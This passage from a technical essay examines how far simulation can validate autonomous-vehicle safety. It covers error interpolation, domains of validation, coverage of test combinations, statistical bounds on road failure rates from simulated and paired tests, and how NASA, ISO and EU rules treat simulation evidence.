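No engineer would test all those combinations for a braking model, because they can use physics to estimate the error in untested conditions. Suppose the simulation leaves out a 0.04-second delay before the brakes take hold. The simulated stopping distance will then be too short by the distance the car travels in that time, which is 0.44 m at 40 km/h and 0.67 m at 60 km/h. A team that measured only those two errors could correctly estimate that the error at 50 km/h is halfway between them, at 0.56 m.

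Interpolation works here because the error changes slowly and predictably. In general, let e(x) be the simulation's error under condition x, and let L be the fastest rate at which that error can change. If a and b are two validation points a distance h apart, the error at any x between them satisfies

|e(x)| ≤ max(|e(a)|, |e(b)|) + L·h/2

since x is never more than h/2 from the nearer point. Say the simulator overstates the detection distance by 1 m both at 5 lux and at 10 lux (lux is a unit of illumination). If the error can change by at most 0.4 m per lux, it is no larger than 2 m anywhere in between. Engineers can often derive L for brakes and tyres from the equations. For a neural network looking at a street they usually don't know it, and without L the two validation points don't limit the error between them at all.

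A simulation that matches track tests at two validation points may still be wrong between them. A pedestrian looks dark against a well-lit stretch of road, but bright in the car's headlights against an unlit one. Somewhere between these two cases, the pedestrian's coat and the road are equally bright, and the pedestrian nearly disappears. A team could run paired tests of both cases and find that the detector succeeds each time, on the track and in simulation. In the middle, detection depends on faint differences in colour and texture, which a simulator may well get wrong. If it makes the coat slightly too distinct, the detector can succeed in simulation where it would fail on a real road.

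Because the network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, a hit-or-miss result can flip and flip back between two tested conditions, and the rate L is then infinite. Interpolation still has some value, since most small changes to most images have no such effect, but it gives only a statistical expectation. The team has to check that expectation with further paired tests, some of them at randomly chosen conditions between the original points.

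Beyond the outermost validated points, it is hard even to decide what counts as close. Oberkampf and colleagues describe the distance between a new case and the validated ones as "a topological question applied to an ill-defined space". Is a child in a dark coat closer to an adult in a dark coat or to a child in a light one? For a person the answer may depend on the purpose of the comparison, and for a neural network it depends on what the network learned. Oberkampf and colleagues also doubt that calibration is a convincing starting point for extrapolation, because tuning a model to match existing experiments doesn't fully assess the uncertainty of its predictions elsewhere.

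A proven bound on the network's local robustness could in principle supply the missing limit on how quickly results change. But a small change in a scene can change some pixels in the image a lot. If a pedestrian 25 metres away moves 10 centimetres sideways, their outline shifts by 4 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and pixels along that outline change from the brightness of the road to the brightness of the coat. A guarantee that allows each pixel to change by 1% doesn't cover this change.

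A bound on a more meaningful change, such as dimming the whole image by up to 20%, would be more useful because it could cover a range of lighting at once. It would have to hold for both the real and synthetic images, and dimming an image evenly still differs from switching off one street lamp, which also moves the shadows.

### A software update changes the match

In a paired test of a driving system, the same software processes real camera images on the track and synthetic ones in the simulator. The agreement between the two results therefore depends on both the simulator and the software, and it can change when only the software does. For example, an older detector might recognize pedestrians by their outline, which the simulator draws well. If an update makes the detector rely more on the texture of clothing, which the simulator draws badly, the validated domain may shrink even though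 the simulator hasn't changed.

The KITTI experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. On images made from outlines, one detector had more than four times as many inconsistent detections as another, even with the best filter for each. Part of the gap may reflect how many objects each detector finds, and updating a detector would usually change less than switching to a different one. Still, a domain measured with one detector may not apply to the next.

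NASA's standard supports revalidation after such changes, though it wasn't written for driving software. It requires a record of the domain of validation and explains that maintaining a record means re-establishing its contents after any change to the simulation or the real system. It also calls for criteria for deciding when changes to the real system have made a simulation obsolete. A developer could object that the simulator represents only the street and the sensors, so new driving software leaves the modelled system unchanged. That objection is reasonable if the team validated only the sensor data, such as the brightness of a coat in the image, but not if the team claims that the simulator predicts whether the car detects the pedestrian, because the software produces that result.

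Revalidation can reuse earlier data. NASA suggests archiving the test procedures and the referent data so that engineers can repeat the comparison later. For single images and replays, the team can run the new detector on the stored recordings and their synthetic counterparts without driving again. Closed-loop results take more work to update. If the new software brakes earlier, the camera images from that moment on will differ from those in the old recordings. The team then needs new track runs, at least for the scenes where the old and new software behave differently.

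The Waymo school bus recall, which followed a software update, shows why evidence from earlier software may not apply to a new version. Even if simulated and physical tests of the earlier software had agreed perfectly in every school bus scene, they might not have shown whether simulation would reveal the new fault.

### What does a coverage figure cover?

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation and instead requires test cases to cover all the essential scenarios within the operational design domain. Several methods are meant to make this coverage systematic. One, reviewed in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes scenarios with adjustable parameters and explores them in simulation, on proving grounds and in traffic. Another sorts recorded trajectories into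 clusters, which could help a team find kinds of traffic that its tests missed.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides coverage into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they include the combinations of conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if conditions occur in them as often as the domain's description prescribes. Achieving both is hard with a limited number of tests. If one night crossing in a thousand combines a dark coat, a broken lamp and oncoming headlights, a representative sample of 500 night crossings has only a 39% chance of including that combination.

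A team can test every pair of conditions without running all 9.8 million combinations. The ten attributes of the night crossing have 1,125 possible pairs of values, such as a dark coat with heavy rain. Each test contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include all of them. These tests would catch any disagreement that arises from just two conditions. But there are 15,000 possible sets of three values, and 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of them, or 32%. A disagreement that needs the dark coat, the broken lamp and the headlights together would probably go unnoticed. The 2026 paper makes a similar criticism of an earlier sampling method, which needs substantially fewer scenarios but doesn't account for interactions between attributes.

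A coverage figure also has to specify which tests it counts. A developer could simulate all 9.8 million combinations and truthfully report complete coverage of its catalogue after comparing simulation with reality in only forty of them. The simulated runs cover the operational design domain, but the domain of validation depends on the forty comparisons. Only coverage by real-world comparison supports the third premise, and it is more expensive to obtain. Both figures also depend on the team's list of attributes, so neither will show that an attribute such as dirt on the lens is missing from it.

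Engineers can at least use the coverage of paired tests to decide where to run the next ones. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend testing where they expect a model to be inaccurate, to find the boundary of its usefulness. They also suggest estimating that boundary with alternative models or expert opinion. For the night crossing, a team could make the track gradually wetter until the simulated and track results differ. It could also run two different simulators and look for conditions where their results start to differ. At least one simulator must be wrong in those conditions, which is a good reason to test them on the track.

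### Shrinking the road to fit the simulator

A developer who can't extend the domain of validation to cover the operational design domain can shrink the operational design domain instead. This is probably the most effective reply. Suppose a robotaxi service runs only on dry, well-lit streets, at one fixed speed, with no parked cars along the kerb. That fixes five of the ten attributes: speed, lighting, rainfall, water on the road and parked cars. The other five have 3,125 combinations, and testing each one once, at ten-minute intervals, would take about 22 days rather than 186 years.

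An operator can choose the streets, hours and weather, but it cannot stop pedestrians from wearing dark coats or walking in unexpected directions, or oncoming cars from having badly aimed headlights. Restricting the domain therefore works best for conditions that appear on a map or in a weather forecast. It also makes the product less useful, and a developer that wants to expand will eventually have to widen the domain.

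The restricted car still has to detect when conditions change, so developers can add a monitor that recognizes unfamiliar conditions. One signal could be the driving network's uncertainty, which was sometimes informative in *Mind the Gap!*. But when unfamiliar conditions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is usually right. Suppose one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a monitor recognizes 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and miss 5 unfamiliar scenes. If the car stopped or slowed down for every alarm, more than 90% of those reactions would be to false alarms.

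Someone also has to validate the monitor, ideally in conditions that the developer hasn't thought of. A monitor typically judges whether a scene is unfamiliar by comparing it with the data used to train the detector, rather than with the conditions in which the simulator was validated. Those data might include plenty of wet nights even if every paired test took place on a dry track. The monitor would then not flag a wet night, although the car had left the simulator's domain of validation.

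An alarm also has to come early enough for the car to stop, and it has to lead to the right action. The Waymo car detected the water but kept driving along the flooded road.

### Widening the domain with road data

A simulator's domain of validation can also grow while the car is in service. NASA considers it justified to extend the domain when a model makes predictions beyond the existing data and new operational data confirm them. It expects this to happen for models in long-term use and advises teams to keep the relevant data.

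A large fleet could collect such data far faster than any test track. If its cars recorded 10,000 night crossings a day and no combination repeated, they would cover all 9.8 million in under three years. But combinations often repeat in real traffic, so the fleet would record common ones thousands of times and miss some of the rare ones, where the simulator most needs checking.

NASA's note concerns predictions that later data prove correct, so a drive that engineers used to adjust the simulator doesn't count. In a sound procedure, engineers would freeze the simulator, use it to predict the result of each new drive from the starting conditions, and only then compare the prediction with what happened. They would also have to shrink the validated domain wherever the predictions were wrong. Most recorded drives will be uneventful, so they would mainly extend the region in which the simulator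 correctly predicts success.

Widening the domain this way requires the car to drive in the new conditions before anyone knows whether the simulator is right about them. That may be acceptable with a safety driver on board or at low speed. It is harder to justify for a driverless car, because the simulated test was meant to find failures before they could harm a pedestrian. Each software update also makes it uncertain how much of the accumulated evidence still applies.

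### Warning labels

Until the domain has grown, NASA has a rule for results from outside it. NASA requires engineers either to keep a simulation within its permitted uses and its domains of verification and validation, or to attach a warning to the results. The warning has to give the type of limit exceeded, how far the simulation exceeded it, and the likely consequences for the results. For a simulated crossing in the rain, it might read:

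> This simulation was used outside its domain of validation. It was validated only on dry roads, but this test simulated 2 mm of standing water. Reflections may hide the pedestrian, so the simulated detection distance may be too long by an unknown amount.

NASA does not require carmakers to follow this rule, but it would suit them well. Developers can still run a simulation that carries a warning and learn from its results. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian in the rain, engineers have good reason to investigate, whether or not they have validated the simulator for rain. If the car stops in time but the simulator hasn't been validated for rain, the result can't support the third premise, and the warning keeps anyone from counting it as support. Software could compare the inputs of every simulated test with the validated ranges and attach the warnings automatically. A developer that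 reports ten million simulated kilometres without a failure could then add how many of them carried no warning.

The rule would apply to Waymo's tornado and elephant examples, unless the company has real encounters to compare them with. It would be hard to state how far such scenes lie outside the domain, because there is no scale for measuring the distance between an ordinary street and one with an elephant in it. These scenes are at least obviously unusual, but an ordinary-looking crossing seen through a dirty lens would get no label if the team had never recorded lens dirt as a condition.

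## From no simulated failures to a road failure rate

If a team leaves out every test that needs a warning label and the car passes all the rest, the fourth premise of the safety claim holds. The team's estimate of the probability of failure on the road then depends much more on the number of real tests than on the number of simulated ones.

### What zero failures show

Let p_S be the simulated failure rate, the probability that the car fails in a simulated scene drawn at random. The chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p_S)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

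(1 − p_S)^n = 0.05, so p_S ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten million tests without a failure, a team can have 95% confidence that p_S is at most 3 in 10 million. If p_S were higher, ten million tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

The rule requires scenes to come up in the tests as often as they do on the road. In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues write the failure rate as

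p = ∫ fail(x)·Op(x) dx

where fail(x) is 1 if the car fails in scene x and 0 if it passes, and Op(x) describes how often the scene occurs in operation. A catalogue that contains every combination of conditions once has different frequencies, so its results don't give this rate directly. A team can correct for that if it knows the real frequencies. If the car fails in one night crossing in 1,000, and night crossings make up 2% of all scenes, they contribute one failure per 50,000 scenes, however many of them the team simulates.

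The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the ten million tests are 10,000 recorded scenes with 1,000 slight variations of each. If the variations of a scene always have the same result, the team has effectively run only 10,000 tests, and the bound is a thousand times weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence remains if an assessor isn't sure that tests are independent. In that case, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of isolated failures.

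### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to real driving. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

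That optimistic case assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to record 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure formula requires only about 4 million miles for injuries.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. The formula would apply to those miles only if nobody had died and the software had stayed the same throughout, and Waymo's recall reports show that the software changed. The record is already informative about more common events. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars were in about 185. It also reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse.

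A new software version has no road miles before its release, which is when developers most want simulation to supply the missing evidence.

### Adding the missed failures

Two bounds connect the simulated failure rate to p_R, the failure rate on the road. Both are derived here from elementary probability, and neither comes from NASA or ASME.

For the additive bound, pair each road scene with its simulated version. Every road failure either shows up in simulation as well or is a missed failure. Failures that show up in both can't be more common than simulated failures as a whole, so

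p_R ≤ p_S + q

where q is the share of all scenes that are missed failures. It is much smaller than the miss rate, which counts only real failures. If 10,000 paired tests contain 10 real failures and the simulator misses 5 of them, q is 0.05% and the miss rate is 50%.

Suppose a team runs m paired tests, drawn as scenes occur on the road, and finds no missed failure. By the rule of three, q is at most 3/m. With 10 million simulated tests and 1,000 paired ones, the bound is

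p_R ≤ 0.0000003 + 0.003 ≈ 0.003

Each of the two numbers has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that both are high enough is at least 90%. To reach 95% confidence overall, the team can calculate each at 97.5%, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7.

The ten million simulated tests account for one ten-thousandth of this bound, so running a billion more would leave it at 0.003. If the scenes are night crossings and a fleet meets 10,000 of them a day, a failure rate at the bound would mean 30 failures a day.

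Simulation contributes nothing here. If the simulated car never failed, every pair without a missed failure is one in which the real car passed too. A thousand real passes are enough on their own to show that p_R is at most 0.003, and with 95% confidence instead of 90%. The additive bound becomes useful only if a team has another reason to believe that q is small. For example, if the error in simulated stopping distance is certainly below one metre and every simulated stop leaves two metres to spare, the simulation can't have missed a braking failure in those scenes. Nobody has a comparable argument for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

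### Dividing by the share that simulation shows

The ratio bound uses the miss rate, β. Simulation reproduces a share 1 − β of the real failures, so the simulated failure rate has to be at least (1 − β)·p_R. Rearranging gives

p_R ≤ p_S/(1 − β)

Only real failures are needed to estimate β. Suppose engineers recreate 30 representative real failures in simulation and the car fails again in all 30. Setting (1 − β)^30 to 0.05 gives β ≈ 0.095, so the miss rate is at most about 0.1. With ten million clean simulated tests, the bound is

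p_R ≤ 0.0000003/0.9 ≈ 0.00000033

again with at least 90% confidence. This is about 9,000 times lower than the additive bound. The fleet with 10,000 night crossings a day would have at most about one failure in 300 days.

The ratio bound also tolerates a fairly high miss rate. If the simulator missed 3 of the 30 failures, β could be as high as 24%, but the bound would rise only to 0.0000004. Even with a miss rate of 90%, the bound would be only ten times higher than with a perfect simulator. It becomes useless only when β gets close to 1.

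The 30 failures are hard to collect. A car that meets this bound fails at most once in 3 million scenes, so it would need at least 90 million real scenes to produce them. With that much data, the team could estimate the failure rate to within about 36% by dividing failures by scenes, without a simulator. In practice, the failures will therefore come from older software, other cars or staged tests. The simulator's miss rate on those failures may not apply to the failures that the current car still has, and the difference is likely to be large because of how developers use simulators.

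### Repairing what the simulator shows

Developers use simulation to find faults, which they then repair. Suppose a car has 1,000 faults, each causing one real failure per million scenes, and the simulator can reveal 950 of them. The table shows the effect of the repairs, assuming that each repair fully fixes its fault, none creates a new fault, and the simulator gives no false alarms.

| Faults repaired | Real failures per million scenes | Simulated failures per million scenes | Miss rate |
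|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 950 | 5% |
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 940 | 60 | 10 | 83% |
| 950 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The car is now 20 times safer, so the simulator has worked very well for finding faults. But it can't show any of the 50 faults that remain. Its miss rate for the current car is therefore 100%, and the test report lists no failures.

A team that still used the original miss rate of 5% could run ten million tests, see no failures and conclude that p_R is below 0.00000032. The true rate is 0.00005, about 160 times higher. With the correct β of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

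This can happen without anyone cheating. If a simulator can produce no failures for a car, any failures the car still has are ones the simulator misses. Training a driving system in the same simulator that later tests it can have a similar effect, because training tends to remove the failures that the simulator can produce. A repair may also fix some faults that the simulator misses, for instance if training on more night scenes improves the detector generally. That lowers the real failure rate, but the simulator still misses the failures that remain.

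The repair model of Zhao and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It considers one fault that causes a failure with probability p in a random road scene. If engineers test t such scenes and repair the fault when they find it, the expected failure rate afterwards is p(1 − p)^t. Tests aimed at likely trouble spots trigger the fault with a different probability, d, so the expected rate is p(1 − d)^t. If p is 1 in 10,000, testing 10,000 random scenes leaves 37% of the original risk on average. The same number of aimed tests leaves less than 0.01% if d is 1 in 1,000. If the simulator can't reproduce the fault, d is zero and the whole risk remains after any number of tests.

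Counting faults can also misstate the miss rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. In the example above, if each hidden fault caused failures 20 times as often as a visible one, the simulator would show 95% of the faults before any repairs but miss 51% of the failures.

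### Fresh failures from the road

The most direct remedy is to measure the miss rate again after the repairs, using scenes where the repaired software fails on real roads. In the example, the software would pass all of these scenes in simulation. After ten such scenes, the team could be 95% confident that the miss rate is at least 74%. It would need to test about 200,000 road scenes to find those ten.

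Those ten failures would also give a direct estimate of the road failure rate, with a 95% upper bound of about 85 per million scenes, so the team would no longer need the simulator to estimate it. The team would still have learned that it shouldn't rely on a lack of simulated failures for the next release.

Deaths are too rare for this check, but near misses and injury crashes may be common enough. Waymo's roughly 185 injury crashes would be enough for a useful estimate if the company recreated each one with the software that was driving at the time. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so engineers would first have to decide which ones involved a failure by the driving system. They would also have to assume that the simulator reproduces fatal errors as well as it reproduces minor ones.

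When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian during a test drive, nobody sees whether the car would have hit them. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, and that the answer depends on the model they use. This becomes circular if a team uses its simulator to decide which interventions prevented a crash, because it will discard the failures that the simulator can't show, and the miss rate will look very low.

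Salako and Muhammad mainly study a different weakness in road data. Their example is a safety monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. They show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. This is another reason to record the two kinds of failure separately.

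### Simulating rare scenes more often

Importance sampling makes simulated tests more efficient by choosing dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If h(x) is how often scene x occurs in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

p̂_S = (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ)·Op(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ)

Suppose one scene in 10,000 combines a dark coat with a broken street lamp, and the simulated car fails in a tenth of those scenes. With ordinary sampling, a team would need about 10 million tests to see 100 failures. If half of its tests use such scenes, it needs only about 2,000. Each failure then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and both methods estimate one failure per 100,000 scenes.

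The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If broken lamps are twice as common as the team thinks, its estimate will be half the correct value. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator that amplifies rare critical events. TeraSim's mix of crash types and road layouts closely matches crash data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, but there were no real data to compare with its traffic density, vehicle speeds and waiting times at traffic lights.

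*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the method behind such a match. Simulated drivers make human errors with certain probabilities, and a program adjusts those probabilities until each type of crash is about as common as in real data. The adjustment relies on the assumption that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. That seems reasonable for rare errors by one driver, but if a crash requires two drivers to make the same error independently, doubling the probability would quadruple the crashes. The program repeats the adjustment several times, which should correct some of the resulting mismatch.

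Engineers also must guess which scenes are dangerous for the car they are testing, and a bad guess can make importance sampling less efficient than ordinary sampling. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) reduces this risk by mixing several ways of choosing scenes, then correcting statistically for the ones that work badly. The correction is harder to estimate when a scene has many variables.

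Importance sampling estimates p_S with fewer runs, but it doesn't reveal failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce. If the simulated camera always detects the dark coat, simulating that scene 5,000 times as often still produces no failures.

### Combining paired tests with extra simulations

Other methods use paired tests to correct the results of a larger set of simulations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a technique called control variates. With m paired tests and n additional simulated ones, they estimate the average real result as

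μ̂ = (1/m) Σ (Fᵢ − c·Gᵢ) + (1/n) Σ c·G′ⱼ

Here Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the real and simulated results of a pair, G′ⱼ is the result of an additional simulation, and c is a number that sets how much weight the simulator gets. The first sum corrects the simulator's bias, and the second uses the cheap extra runs. With the best choice of c, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F)/m)·(1 − ρ²·n/(n + m))

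where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, tried this on real drives through intersections and simulated reconstructions of them, measuring how close the car came to another vehicle. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulations to 138 pairs reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives. For a walking robot whose real and simulated results had a correlation of only 0.07, 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

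An average distance is much easier to estimate than a failure rate. If each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the simulator gives no false alarms, then

ρ² = (p_S/p_R)·(1 − p_R)/(1 − p_S) ≈ 1 − β

for rare failures. With a miss rate of 5%, a very large number of simulations could therefore remove about 95% of the variance. Once engineers have repaired every visible fault, all simulated results are zero and the extra runs carry no information.

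If the real car also passes every paired test, the estimated variance is zero, the same problem that V&V 20's formula has when there are no failures. A car with 50 real failures per million scenes would pass 1,000 paired tests without a failure 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues don't propose their method for this purpose. They focus on averages, leave rare extreme outcomes to future work and call their kind of validation only one part of validating a full system. They also assume that teams pick scenes at random from the target conditions, whereas real test programmes often favour interesting ones.

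*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, prediction-powered inference, with confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. The paper tests the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, up to 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72, the interval became 14% narrower, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. When the correlation was about −0.05, simulation gave no benefit.

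They also tested the effect of adding up to 50,000 extra simulation runs. Their main method stopped improving within the first 5,000, because the 60 pairs limited how well it could correct the simulator. Badithela and colleagues criticize the control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val*, which in their experiments could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the real failure rate can't be much lower than 3/m, whatever the method, unless the team assumes something about the miss rate. Suppose the real failure rate is slightly below 3/m and the simulator misses every failure. The simulated tests will always be clean, and all m paired tests will be clean slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that gave an upper bound below the true rate for this record would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time, too often for 95%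 confidence.

### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian methods make such assumptions explicit. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for how safe the car might be, and updates it as evidence arrives. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs and uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

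*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RAND's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is barely more dangerous than a human. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

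The 90% confidence needs evidence, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. The paper also mentions that simulation without failures would strengthen this confidence. How much it should do so depends on h, the probability that an unsafe car would pass every simulated test because its faults stayed hidden. If a safe car would almost certainly pass, then passing every test multiplies the odds that the car is safe by about 1/h.

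With initial confidence of 50% and h at 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, or 83%, and the number of clean road miles needed falls from 273 million to 124 million. But running more simulations can't reduce h below the share of unsafe cars whose dangerous faults are all hidden. Each round of repairs also raises h, because an unsafe car that has been through those repairs will usually pass. If h reaches 100%, the clean record doesn't reduce the road miles needed at all.

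Another approach treats simulation like a city where the car has already driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has covered 69 million clean miles in city A and is about to enter city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. Their later paper on scenario-based testing suggests reasoning in a similar way from simulation to the road.

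Applying the 2020 formula that way gives the surprising result that the car needs more road miles after more simulated miles without a death. For example, an assessor might have 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human in simulation, and 95% confidence that the road is no more dangerous than the simulator. After a billion simulated miles without a death, the car then needs about 20 million road miles, also without a death. After 10 billion simulated miles, it needs 111 million, and after 100 billion, about a billion.

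Simulating more miles without a failure weakens the conclusion because the record becomes implausibly good. Even a car 100 times safer than a human driver should cause about one death in 10 billion miles and 11 in 100 billion. If a simulator records none in 100 billion miles, the most likely explanation under these worst-case assumptions is that it makes driving too easy. Such distances are realistic, since Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020.

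*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving a car's earlier miles partial weight when it moves to a new area, rather than counting all or none of them. Someone could weight simulated miles the same way. At a weight of one in a thousand, 10 billion simulated miles would count as 10 million road miles. But the simulated record can't justify that weight, because a safe car in a good simulator and an unsafe car in a bad one can produce the same clean record.

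A developer can also limit the risk while it collects real evidence by releasing cars in stages, an approach Salako and Muhammad describe from earlier work by Bishop and others. A small fleet drives first, and its failure-free miles support a conservative prediction for a limited distance ahead. The prediction improves as more miles pass without a failure, so the developer can add cars without relying on the simulator to estimate their failure rate.

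## What regulators accept simulation as proof of

Authorities have to decide whether to approve a new car before the first fleet goes into service, when most of the road evidence doesn't exist yet. In the EU, and under UN rules that should take effect in January 2027, manufacturers can use simulation to support an approval but can't get one with simulation alone. Aviation and medical regulators give simulation more weight in a few areas, but their reasons for doing so apply much better to a car's brakes than to its pedestrian detector.

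### Accreditation, evidence and approval

People use "certification" for several formal decisions, and a simulated test can play a part in three of them.

The US Department of Defense defines accreditation as an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. For the night crossing, a simulator might be accredited as "suitable for predicting stopping distances on dry roads from 30 to 70 km/h." Because accreditation concerns the simulator, it would apply to any car with a validated braking model, even if the car were dangerous.

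Assessors judge simulation evidence separately for each claim in a safety case. They might accept 10,000 simulated crossings as evidence that a car gives way to pedestrians it has detected, but not that its camera detects pedestrians in dark coats, even though the simulator is the same.

An authority decides whether to approve the car for sale or operation, based on the whole safety case, physical tests and usually an audit of the manufacturer.

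NASA-STD-7009 comes closest to accreditation. It requires a record of a simulation's permitted uses and a graded assessment for the decision-maker, but it sets no general pass mark. V&V 20 goes only as far as estimating the error in one quantity at one validation point. Neither standard includes a procedure for approving a vehicle, so calling a driving system "certified to NASA-STD-7009" could mean at most that someone graded its simulator by NASA's rules.

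A standard for accrediting driving simulators has existed only since October 2026. ISO (2026) describes ISO/PAS 34506 as a qualification scheme for open- and closed-loop virtual test environments. The scheme doesn't cover individual models, such as a model of the brakes, or the performance of the driving system. An engineer could therefore use V&V 20 for the braking model and the ISO scheme for the assembled simulator. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, assessors look at how well the environment performs, how developers built it and how they use it. A qualified simulator can support an application under the UN rules, but the manufacturer must still meet the requirements of those rules.

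Siddartha Khastgir, who co-led the ISO work, also co-wrote the studies of decisive features. Those studies concluded that a close match between simulation and reality is not evidence that safety transfers to the road. Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods", which may well mean learned scene generators.

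### What the EU asks for

A European approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including lane keeping, responding to a car that cuts in, and braking for a pedestrian dummy. The European Commission says that simulation "shall not be a substitute for physical tests" in this set, and that manufacturers can't base an approval on simulations alone.

The ban on relying solely on simulation applies to the approval as a whole, not to each dangerous condition within it. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the car remains under safe control in every condition that it may meet within its operational design domain but that the authority doesn't test. The Commission allows simulation for this purpose, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage. A car could therefore pass the dummy test on a dry track, while the evidence that it also stops in fog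 comes entirely from a simulator.

A manufacturer that uses simulation this way has to write a "simulation handbook" for the credibility assessment. Much of it would be familiar to a user of V&V 20. The manufacturer documents how it verified the code, estimates the numerical errors, identifies the inputs that matter most and calculates how their uncertainties affect the result. If the result is very uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Simulations that involve chance must also be exactly repeatable, so a team that uses a diffusion model would have to store the random noise used to generate every image.

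The rules are much looser on how closely simulation has to match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement and justifies its own tolerance, and the Commission gives no figure for either. In the credibility rules, the Commission asks for correlation between simulated outcomes and physical tests but not for a miss rate, and a simulator can correlate closely on routine scenes and still miss every failure. The manufacturer can also choose among several kinds of validation, from validating separate models of the sensors or the vehicle to validating the integrated system.

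The authority must assess the handbook but can choose whether to carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. It may not substitute its own judgment of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* criticized credibility assessments for relying on self-reported information, and that criticism applies here.

The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", which goes further than anything the NASA or ASME standards require. A team can argue from physics that a brake simulation meets this requirement, but nobody has a reliable way to show it for simulated tests of a detector on street scenes. NASA would attach a warning to detector results from outside the validation scope.

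The EU's scheme resembles NASA's. Both assess the management of the simulation, the people, the origin of the data, verification, validation and uncertainty, and the Commission's definition of calibration uses "referent", an unusual word that also appears in NASA's standard. But the regulation doesn't cite NASA-STD-7009. It cites ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, for its method of deciding how critical a simulation is, and ISO 9001, on quality management, for the competence of staff. The two schemes probably have some common origins, but a high grade under NASA's standard has no legal status in an EU approval.

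The regulation quantifies "acceptably rare" in a footnote, which gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may argue for a different measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the footnote's target would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme limits most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 cars driving day and night would need more than two years to accumulate those hours. Authorities therefore cannot expect manufacturers to demonstrate the target on the road before approval.

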